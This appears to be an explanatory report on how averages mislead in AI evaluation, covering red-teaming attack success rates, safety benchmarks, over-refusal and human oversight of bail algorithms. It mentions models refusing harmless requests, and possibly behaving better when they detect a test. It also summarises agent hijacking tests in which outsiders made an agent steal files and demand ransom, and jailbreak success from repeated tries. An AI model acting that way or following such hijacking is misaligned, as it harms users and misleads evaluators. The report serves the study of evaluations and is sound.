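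Most people who missed a defect had checked something. Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would show this, but running the supplied example again would not. In five of the 35 cases, the participant had the evidence on screen and misread it. Confidence was little help in finding the failures, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

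Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful afterwards, but on average it did not. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible one and 40% of those that came after. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately afterwards, and only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. (Those counts make 37% overall, not 40%, so one of the paper's figures must be slightly off.) It looks as if vigilance rose briefly and then slumped, and the two changes cancelled out in the average. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

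Their eye-tracking data come close to a Simpson reversal. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the rate was 7.4 per minute higher on the task they got right. A company that used the pooled figure to detect inattentive reviewers could flag people when they were doing their best work. After adjustment for time on task and other factors, the link between this rate and success within each person was too uncertain to use either way.

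Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Berger and colleagues found that most earlier experiments lacked this kind of feedback. However, every participant received the feedback, and they had also had more practice by the second half, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

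## What does an average attack success rate hide in red-teaming?

Unlike reviewers, who deal with an AI system's mistakes as they come, red-teamers look for them, often before release, by trying to make the system do something harmful. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, call red-teaming a central method of evaluating generative AI. Developers and researchers often sum up the results as an attack success rate, and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

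To measure an attack success rate, a red team picks a set of harmful goals, such as getting a model to help with a phishing website, and decides how many times to try each one. A person or another AI model marks each response as a success or a failure. The team then uses a rule to combine the marks into a single percentage. Two teams can differ on all of these choices and still call the result an attack success rate.

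### One success in many tries

Which team looks better can depend entirely on how the results of repeated tries are combined into a score. In an invented example, two teams attack the same model with the same 100 goals and make 20 tries at each. Team A's method works 80% of the time on 30 of the goals and never on the other 70. Team B's method works 10% of the time on every goal.

| Rule | Team A | Team B |
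|---|---|---|
| Average over single tries | 24% | 10% |
| Goals with at least one success in 20 tries | 30% | 88% |

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

For team B this is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. Team A can't get past 30%, however often it tries. Team A leads with up to three tries per goal, and team B leads with four or more.

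Which rule to use depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The single-try figure is closer to the real risk if a company bans an account after one suspicious request, while the repeated-try figure is closer if attackers can retry freely. Team A's 24% average also doesn't describe any single goal, because its method works 80% of the time on some goals and never on the others.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found similar differences when it tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that attempts to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks. One task was to send a harmless email. Another, to steal the user's files and demand a ransom, had a low success rate but would do far more damage. When CAISI tried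 each attack 25 times, an average of 80% succeeded at least once. If every try had had a 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded at least once, so some must have had almost no chance on any try.

Results can differ just as much between settings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An average over the two settings would misstate the risk for someone who uses only one of them.

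The "at least one success" rule stops being informative after enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model at least once, although the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports two very different success rates from a single project. About 3% of the 1.8 million attempts in its contest succeeded, but on the benchmark the organisers built from the contest data, attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested.

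### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a population of goals, a definition of success, and limits on what the attacker can do. They set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it had.

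Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 0.89 for a new attack method and 0.31 for an older one on the same model. The older method got one response per goal, while the new one got 392 (eight from each of 49 settings of the model), and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The figures therefore don't show that the new method is better. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries too.

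Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 questions from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and put each one, unaltered, to Meta's Llama 2 7B model 50 times, using a setting that made its responses vary a lot. For 83% of the questions, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In the original comparison, the unaltered questions scored 31% with one response each, while the best attack method scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the best method's apparent advantage over asking the unaltered questions seems to come from the number of tries.

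In another of their experiments, the average hid changes that cancelled out. At most settings of Llama 2, about 20% of single responses succeeded, but as the responses became more random, the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose. Many goals had become less likely to succeed on any one try, while others had gone from practically no chance to a small one. The average over single tries barely moved, but even a small chance per try can make at least one success likely over 49 tries.

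Errors by the judge can make equally safe models look different. The rate one should expect to measure is

(share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures the judge miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the other, it labels 90% and 30% as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that the gap comes from the judge's errors, and a different judge might reverse the ranking.

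The goals themselves may be badly chosen. The paper that introduced the 160 questions reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten questions in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

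Breaking down an average attack success rate by type of harm can also mislead, because nobody has made the questions equally difficult across categories. A model may get easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech, so a high rate in one category could come from the questions rather than a weakness in the model. Comparing categories makes more sense if the questions in each are a fair sample of what people ask, because the rates then measure how often the model gives harmful answers in practice.

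### What a clean result rules out

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high the true rate of harmful responses could be when a red team's attack success rate is zero. If a share *p* of prompts would produce a harmful response, the chance that *n* independent prompts all fail to produce one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate consistent with a zero result at 95% confidence. Finding no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, therefore rules out rates above 0.57%, while finding none in 2,100 rules out rates above 0.14%.

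The next table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a test finds nothing even though the model does produce harm.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

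Existing tests are large enough to detect common harms but much too small to detect rare ones. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 10,000 prompts would pass a 2,100-prompt test about four times out of five, and would produce 100 harmful responses for every million such prompts.

The limit of 0.57% also applies only to the average over all the prompts. If the 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally, each kind has 52 prompts, and finding no successful attacks among those 52 is still consistent with a success rate of up to 5.6% for that kind. Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. A tester who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, has run only one trial.

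Kaur thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss benchmarks, and argues that for fairly common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true, but the single failure can still be evidence of safety. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with one failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would usually fail about five times. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, while a single failure favours the higher one by 1.5 to 1. With rates this low, neither result should change anyone's mind much about which is correct, though a failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of the harm.

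Adding more prompts can't fix a test that differs from real use, because finding no harm puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference may not matter much, since the queries came from ordinary users and the tests are meant to imitate attackers. A model may also have learned to refuse certain wordings but not the same harmful request worded differently, or it may behave better when it detects a test. New attacks can expose weaknesses that repeating old ones would miss. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one that red-teamers developed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time.

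A clean result is also worth little unless the red team's method breaks dangerous models much more often than acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the result favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to favour an attack success rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. If the campaign would break either model 90% of the time, its failure doesn't help distinguish them. Red teams can estimate how often their method breaks a dangerous model by trying it on one they know to be dangerous, but Kaur found that almost none publish the result.

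When testers find no general way around a model's safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the result as a cost to the attacker. Its publisher, FAR.AI, found no general way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Unlike a success rate of 0%, this figure gives some idea of how hard the testers tried.

### People against automated attacks

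Comparisons of people and programs as red-teamers also rely on averages. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site with 30 challenges where people practise attacking language models. The researchers counted a challenge as solved if the user ever succeeded. The table shows their overall result and three other figures, two of which are estimates calculated from their data.

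| Measure | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved, per user and challenge tried | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| The same, on the mix of challenges tried by hand | 47.6% | about 64% |
| Challenges with the higher success rate | 5 | 25 |
| Solutions per 100 attempts | about 2 | about 0.4 |

Breaking the results down by challenge adds little to the overall figure here. Users chose both their challenges and their methods, so the two groups did not face the same mix of targets. On one challenge 85% of users automated their attacks, while on several others only 1% or 2% did. Standardising the mix cuts automation's lead from 22 points to about 17, so there is no Simpson reversal. Automation also had the higher success rate on most individual challenges, and only about 2 to 15 people had used it on each of the five where its rate was lower.

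Other differences between the groups are harder to remove. People who write a program to attack a model are probably more skilled and more determined than people who don't. The researchers also used the number of attempts to classify sessions, initially labelling those with ten or fewer as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up quickly would therefore usually count as working by hand. More than half of the "automated" cases also included some manual work. Attacks succeeded in 63.1% of these mixed cases, compared with 76.9% of purely automated ones.

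People find more solutions per attempt than automated methods do. (Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but 868 such sessions would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. The estimate of 0.4 instead uses the total number of attempts minus the manual ones.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that such figures are hard to interpret because an automated method may make far more attempts and still be quicker or find more weaknesses. Open competitions also attract many beginners, so the average human success rate can understate what a skilled attacker would achieve.

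In an earlier study, people succeeded more often than automated attacks even when successes weren't counted by attempt. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives success rates on three defended models of 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% for people, against 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% for a combination of automated attacks. People's lead ranged from 20 to 65 percentage points depending on the defence, and their advantage was particularly large on harassment and bullying. This doesn't contradict the Crucible result, because the goals, targets and attackers were all different. Both studies predate current models, which may be much better attackers as well as harder targets.

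Automated red-teaming still depends on people to write its instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, such as length and whether they defined harm. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model, method and judge but different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples, and less often when they defined the harm. The reasons are uncertain, because naming a harm more precisely also changes what the attacker asks for, and all the instructions came from five templates. But two teams using the same program on the same model could report different success rates because they worded its instructions differently.

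## What does an average safety score hide?

Red-teamers search for ways to make a model fail, while a safety benchmark gives every model the same prompts. A scorer, usually another AI model, then marks each response safe or unsafe. If the overall score is the percentage of safe responses, it depends on both the model and the mix of prompts, just as reviewers' overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases.

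The people who write the prompts determine that mix. If they write twice as many prompts about privacy as about fraud, privacy counts twice as much in the average score, even if they never decided that it should.

### Safe on some subjects and not on others

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial models against ten written policies, such as bans on misinformation and on impersonating real people. Software from Contreras's company, Aymara, wrote 25 prompts for each policy and scored the responses. Contreras discarded 24 prompts that the software had scored inconsistently. A human rater agreed with 93% of the software's verdicts on a sample of the rest.

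The average score was 73.2%, but averages for individual policies ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy. Cohere's Command R had the lowest overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

The 73.2% average weights each policy equally. Without the privacy policy, it would be 78.7%. If half the prompts had been about privacy and the rest had been split among the other nine policies, the average would be 51.5%, although the models would be just as safe.

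Contreras ran the tests in May and June 2025, so the figures show how widely scores can vary, not how current models perform. The low privacy score also partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as a violation. Contreras includes any impersonation of a public figure, but acknowledges that developers may see it as satire or creative writing.

All of these are differences in level, meaning that a model is safer on some subjects than on others. Heterogeneous effects are differences in how much a safety measure helps or harms on each subject. Suppose a safeguard raises a model's score from 95% to 97% on misinformation and from 25% to 27% on privacy. The levels are far apart, but the effect is 2 percentage points on both subjects. Another safeguard might take a model that scores 60% on both subjects to 80% on one and 40% on the other. The effects are opposite, but the average stays at 60%.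 A low score on one subject therefore shows where a model does badly, but not whether a new safeguard or a human reviewer would help there.

### How well does the average represent its parts?

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. They applied it to 36 models and 19 benchmarks, nearly all of them tests of knowledge and reasoning, not safety. An algorithm first groups the questions to which a model responds in a similar way. Each group then gets a closeness value:

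*K<sub>i</sub>* = exp(−((score of group *i* − overall score) / *b*)<sup>2</sup>)

This is 1 if the group's score equals the overall score, and it falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The number *b*, which depends on how spread out the group scores are, controls how fast it falls. Multiplying each *K<sub>i</sub>* by the group's share of the questions, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives a weight *p<sub>i</sub>* for each of the *k* groups. Then

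Harmony = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*) / log *k*.

Harmony is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. It can be low because one group supplies most of the questions or because many groups score far from the average.

The researchers then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that closely resembled others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It shifted, often significantly, on benchmarks with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The researchers had removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which could explain the difference, but the pattern held when they removed the same share from every benchmark.

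Harmony would be poor at detecting safety problems. Applying the formula to Contreras's ten policy averages gives about 0.92, despite the 71-point gap between the best and the worst. The privacy score is so far from the average that it gets almost no weight, and giving one of ten equally sized groups no weight can lower Harmony only to 0.95. Two equally sized groups with scores of 95% and 25% would get a perfect 1, because both are equally far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to accompany the scores for each group, not to replace them. For safety, the lowest group score is probably more useful than Harmony.

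The choice of questions also affects which model looks best. When two models answer the same questions, a Simpson reversal is impossible because the mix of categories is the same for both. But if each model leads in some categories, which one has the higher average can depend on how many questions come from each category.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, which labels the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill so that users can choose their own mix. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since many of the models had similar scores. Across four ways of choosing 1,000 English questions, a typical model's accuracy varied by about 3.4 points. On a test designed for a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places. The mix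 of questions therefore matters most when the leading models have similar scores.

### One set of answers, five scorers

Two benchmarks can also disagree because they score responses differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that all base their categories on AI companies' usage policies. They gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and had all five benchmarks' scorers judge every response. The next table shows how the scorers judged responses to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

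| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of policy violation | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The models' answers are the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the top row would think the models very unsafe, while one who saw only the bottom row might be fairly satisfied.

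Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. This held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Each scorer also combines a judge model, a set of instructions and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which matters most. The instructions alone can make a large difference. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same judge model and tried 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

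Rankings were more consistent than scores, at least at the extremes. Excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which fails nearly everything, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models. Two models altered to remove their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance, in the middle of the rankings, moved by as many as nine places.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how similarly the benchmarks ranked models within each category, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.85 for fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Many disputed responses were borderline, such as those that explained how data breaches expose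 people but gave no instructions. The benchmarks agreed least on privacy, which was Contreras's worst category, and this is another reason not to read much into the 24.3%.

For comparison, the researchers calculated how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models in different categories, and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. Models that were safer on one type of harm were usually safer on others, so an average from one benchmark ranks the models reasonably well. However, three of the 13 models had lost their tendency to refuse. Including them probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among models a company would seriously consider.

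### A bias fix that helped and harmed

An evaluation of a safety measure should break down the change the measure causes. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models to avoid gender bias and looked for side effects on other kinds of bias. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In half of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For instance, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model is asked which one is good. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other half, the text adds facts that settle the question, such as the teachers' experience and reviews.

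The researchers trained each model on 3,847 gender questions, teaching it to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one. They then tested it on questions about age, religion, disability and other attributes, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy before training. Accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models when they pooled both kinds of question. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, for questions about physical appearance.

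| Model | All questions | Text lacks the answer | Text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose by more on the other, so the two changes partly cancelled out in the average. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but a shift in the mix of questions can't explain the result, because each kind made up about half of the questions both before and after training.

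The pooled figure correctly shows that the models answered more questions correctly. But it is poor evidence that the training had no side effects, because it combines two different kinds of mistake. A model that names someone without evidence may be relying on a stereotype, while one that answers "unknown" when the text gives the answer is being too cautious. The training may have made the models more likely to name a person in questions about appearance, which would raise accuracy when the text gives the answer and lower it when it doesn't. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes.

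The harm was also fairly narrow. On questions whose text didn't contain the answer, physical appearance was the only attribute on which all three models got significantly worse. Only Llama got significantly worse on disability and sexual orientation, and each model's average accuracy across attributes rose by about 3 or 4 points. The researchers didn't train a comparison group on unrelated questions, so some of the changes may come from practice with the multiple-choice format.

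Effects can differ between models too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models with and without scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of it. Two of the three scaffolds lowered average safety by only 0.8 points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. But on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The way safety was measured may explain part of these changes. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it passed on a question, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions typically changed scores by 5 to 20 points.

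Even the direction of an effect can depend on the benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that training Llama 8B on maths problems made it less harmful than the original model on one set of prompts and more harmful on another.

In other cases the breakdown confirms the average. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train models to give as much safe help as they can instead of refusing. These models were as safe as models trained to refuse, or safer, in all four categories of harm, and they were more helpful. Someone choosing between the two methods would have made the same choice from the overall figures.

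### Refusing too much and too little

Contreras's test contains no harmless requests and counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Many benchmarks therefore include harmless requests that look suspicious, to detect over-refusal. Combining both kinds of request into one number creates another cancellation:

score = *u* × (share of harmful requests refused) + (1 − *u*) × (share of harmless requests answered)

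Here *u* is the proportion of harmful requests in the test. *OPIUM* (2026) reports the effects of strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal in a small Qwen model. The bottom row adds the paper's two tests together.

| Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, without a harmful answer | 216 of 320 (67.5%) | 275 of 320 (85.9%) |
| Harmless, with a full answer | 179 of 318 (56.3%) | 122 of 318 (38.4%) |
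| All | 395 of 638 (61.9%) | 397 of 638 (62.2%) |

The intervention prevented 59 harmful answers but also 57 full answers to harmless requests, so the combined score barely moved. The score would have risen by about 11 points if 80% of the requests had been harmful, and fallen by about 14 if only 10% had been. Whether the intervention is worthwhile also depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a related objection to tests that record only whether a model refused or answered, since they can't distinguish a safe model from one that is too cautious or has misunderstood the instruction.

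Researchers disagree about how closely refusing harmless requests is linked to answering harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.84) between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be as strong as about −0.46, which would be a moderate trade-off. But some models do badly on both. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

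The trade-off can also be avoided within a single model. The method that *OPIUM* proposes reduced harmful answers from 32.5% to 27.5% while raising full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 61.3%. Its safety gain was smaller than the simpler intervention's, but it came without the extra refusals.

Over-refusal also varies by topic. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless requests about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Making a model less cautious about everything would therefore be a poor fix, because on illegal activities it would risk more harmful answers and could prevent few needless refusals.

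## Can oversight lower accuracy and still reduce harm?

A needless refusal lowers accuracy as much as a harmful answer. Anyone who reports only accuracy therefore weights all errors equally, perhaps without noticing. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of these, accuracy was the most common measure for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, and more than half of the papers used it.

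Counting every error equally is especially misleading when the serious cases are rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. A reviewer who spotted some of the reoffenders but wrongly flagged a larger number of other people would lower that accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several fields, assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

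### Giving each error a cost

A false positive is an intervention that nobody needed, such as cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A false negative is a failure to intervene when it was necessary. The expected loss is the average harm per case from both:

expected loss = (share of false negatives × cost of a false negative) + (share of false positives × cost of a false positive)

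Both shares are shares of all cases. To decide which of two systems is better, one needs only the cost ratio *r*, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. Setting the cost of a false negative to 1 gives

expected loss = share of false negatives + *r* × share of false positives.

When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary error rate.

In an invented example, an AI checks 10,000 prescriptions. It holds up 500 safe ones and passes 5 dangerous ones. Each safe prescription held up causes 1 unit of harm, and each dangerous one passed causes 1,000. A nervous pharmacist then reviews the AI's decisions, holds up another 100 safe prescriptions and catches 4 of the 5 dangerous ones.

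| | AI alone | AI and pharmacist | Effect of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prescriptions held up | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Dangerous prescriptions passed | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 93.99% | −0.96 points |
| Total harm | 5,500 | 1,600 | −3,900 |

The pharmacist lowers accuracy by almost a point and removes 71% of the harm. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't need it to be right. The review adds 100 units of harm and prevents four dangerous errors, so it breaks even if each of those costs 25. A hospital that is sure a dangerous prescription is more than 25 times as bad as a delayed one can stop arguing about the exact number. (The total leaves out the pharmacist's time, which would cancel the gain if it cost 0.39 units per prescription.)

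A trial could easily miss this benefit. Suppose researchers gave 10,000 prescriptions to the AI alone and another 10,000 to the AI and pharmacist, and the results matched the table. The fall in accuracy would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), but the fall from five dangerous errors to one would not (*p* = 0.2). The researchers would probably report that review made accuracy worse and had no clear effect on dangerous errors, even though the review was meant to prevent those errors.

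### A judge against a bail algorithm

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the same formula to real decisions in the Dane County bail trial. They analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have reoffended after release on a signature, and release as a false negative if the person did reoffend. About 25% of the people in the data reoffended.

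False positives can't be counted directly because of selective labels. But a lottery decided whether the judge saw the recommendation, so both groups have, on average, the same share of people who would not reoffend if released. Each of those people is either released or detained, and the detained ones are the false positives. So if the share of people released without reoffending falls by 2 points when the judge sees the recommendation, the share of false positives must have risen by 2 points.

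Suppose false negatives also fell by 1 point. The recommendation would then raise the expected loss by 1 point if both errors were equally harmful, but lower it if a false positive did less than half as much harm as a false negative. In the actual trial, neither kind of error changed significantly, and the judge's overall error rate stayed the same.

This method assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if they don't know whether the judge saw it. However, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, mentions that the prosecution and defence also had access to the recommendation. Some defendants may have heard about it from their lawyers, though that seems unlikely to have changed their behaviour much.

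To compare the judge with the algorithm alone, the researchers divided the cases by what each of them chose:

- If the judge released someone, the records show whether that person reoffended, and so whether the algorithm's recommendation was right.
- If both chose cash bail, they were right or wrong together, so the case makes no difference to the comparison.
- If the judge required cash bail and the algorithm recommended release, nobody knows who was right.

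Assuming the best and then the worst about the unknown cases gives upper and lower limits on the difference between the judge and the algorithm. The lottery brings these limits closer together, because the researchers could use whichever group revealed more about those whom the algorithm would release. The distance between the limits is

(1 + *r*) × (share of cases the algorithm would release − the part whose behaviour the records reveal).

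The judge's leniency kept this distance small. A judge harsher than the algorithm would have left many more cases unknown.

The algorithm alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant, and the overall comparison of accuracy was inconclusive. The researchers then repeated the test, counting a false positive as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as a false negative. The judge did significantly better when that ratio was at least 1.78. Below that, neither did significantly better. Results were similar for men and non-white people, but ambiguous for women and white people.

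An earlier version of the paper also examines missed court dates (18% of cases) and violent crime (5%). Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on either outcome. For violent crime, the algorithm alone would have been significantly less accurate than the judge. This makes sense, because nearly all cash bail is unnecessary if its only purpose is to prevent something few people would do.

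The team also gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to decide. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge. Llama 3 is old, and it received only a summary of each person's record, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

### A search that found little

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the recommendation. Their rules for when to show it could use only the algorithm's three scores, for missing court, new crime and violent crime. As risk rose, a rule could start or stop showing the recommendation, but it could not then switch back.

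The best rule was to show the recommendation only for people with a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores for the other two risks. This lowered the error rate by 0.01, or one case in 100, compared with never showing it. A separate search for cases in which the judge should follow the algorithm gave a similar rule, which improved the worst-case difference in error rates by only 0.004. That search was deliberately cautious and selected cases only where the algorithm would do better than the judge even on the worst assumption about the unknown cases. Still, splitting the data changed little, so the overall result was a fair summary as far as these scores could show.

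The final report, which includes all the data, suggests why. The recommendation did influence decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the court had the recommendation, against 58% when it didn't. But across all risk scores, 28% of people reoffended when the court had the recommendation, against 27% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

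Their best guess is that the algorithm was poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones, and that bail hardly deterred anyone. People whom the algorithm scored as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Such a weak score is unlikely to identify a group for whom following it helps a lot.
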